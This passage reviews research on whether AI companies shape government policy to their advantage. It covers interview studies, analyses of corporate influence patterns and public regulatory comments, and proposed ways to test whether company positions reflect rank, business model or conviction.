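*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports 17 interviews from early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. It defines regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so weakening a rule can count as well as tightening one. Most interviewees worried that the companies' influence would lead to weak rules or none, whereas critics of AI regulation usually accuse large companies of wanting too much of it. Only three interviewees discussed rules as a way to affect competition, and one of them thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

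The interviewees gave several reasons why a company might support regulation anyway. It might be sincere, want to look better than an unpopular rival, or want to turn its own practices into law so that only its competitors have to change. The last reason fits Anthropic's support for disclosure laws, since the company already published safety reports. It fits the 2026 proposals less well, because they would let the government stop Anthropic's models.

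Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers talk about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academics came up in ten. These counts reflect what a small group of experts noticed and don't measure how much any of these methods achieved. Most of the experts didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy at that point.

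One interviewee described a subtler method, in which companies support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Dean Ball may be an example. As a think-tank fellow, he proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private bodies certify developers, who would then be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. OpenAI later hired him, and he signed the July letter. He published those views before he had the job, so they can't be a result of it, but they may be part of the reason OpenAI hired him.

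Safety research can serve a company's interests too. The legal scholar Tim Wu distinguishes between using technology to avoid a law and using it to change the law, and Yew and Judge apply this distinction to what AI companies have published and told governments. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies. They also call the science of testing too young for detailed legislation, as Anthropic did over SB 1047 and OpenAI did in 2023. Governments then fund more research on testing, and the voluntary policies stay in place.

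This is plausible, but Yew and Judge chose examples to illustrate the idea and didn't measure how often it changed a law. They also accept that the tests may work. In 2024, a sincere company and a cynical one could have written the same letter about immature science. The two companies should behave differently once the science improves, and by 2026 Anthropic was asking for compulsory tests.

Sincere people may also be relying on evidence that interested parties have selected. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that AI companies produce or pay for much of the research on AI and choose which failures to explain in public. They found that an article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy hadn't disclosed the business ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president of Meta. They propose laws that would force the release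 of evidence now, before anyone has proved the harm.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles published around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation and disputed readings of existing law were among the most common. But the method would also count the first claim if it came from an economist who sincerely believed it and had no shares in AI.

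The largest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examines comments submitted on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US agencies. It excludes short and duplicate comments and uses a language model to find the citations in the remaining 2,664. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses. We would not expect these results if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material in their formal comments.

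Businesses weren't unusual in citing their own work either. Just 38 commenters, ten of them businesses, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But they couldn't measure whether any citation influenced an official, and companies have other ways to reach officials, such as a chief executive's phone call to the president.

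### Data that would separate the explanations

None of these studies set out to compare rank, business model and conviction, but researchers could use the comments that Tran and colleagues collected to do so. Businesses wrote 709 of them, and many organisations commented more than once. Researchers could record whether each comment supported binding rules, along with the company's rank and main source of income at the time. Comments from before and after a change like Meta's in April 2026 would be the most useful. Conviction would be easiest to test at a company that replaced its chief executive but kept the same business model.

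To separate selection from the influence of the job, researchers would have to ask new employees at several developers how dangerous they think AI is, then ask them again a year later, including those who had left. Differences on the first day would point to selection, while differences that appeared later could come from owning shares, the influence of colleagues, or working with unreleased models, which might give employees good reasons to worry. Comparing colleagues who own valuable shares with those who don't would help isolate the effect of the financial stake.

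A simpler test is to compare how often Meta's and Anthropic's staff signed the July letter anonymously. The list gives the employers of the 267 people who had done so by the first evening. If Meta's staff hid their names much more often, others there were probably afraid to sign at all, and more Meta employees agree with Zhao than the 62 signatures suggest.
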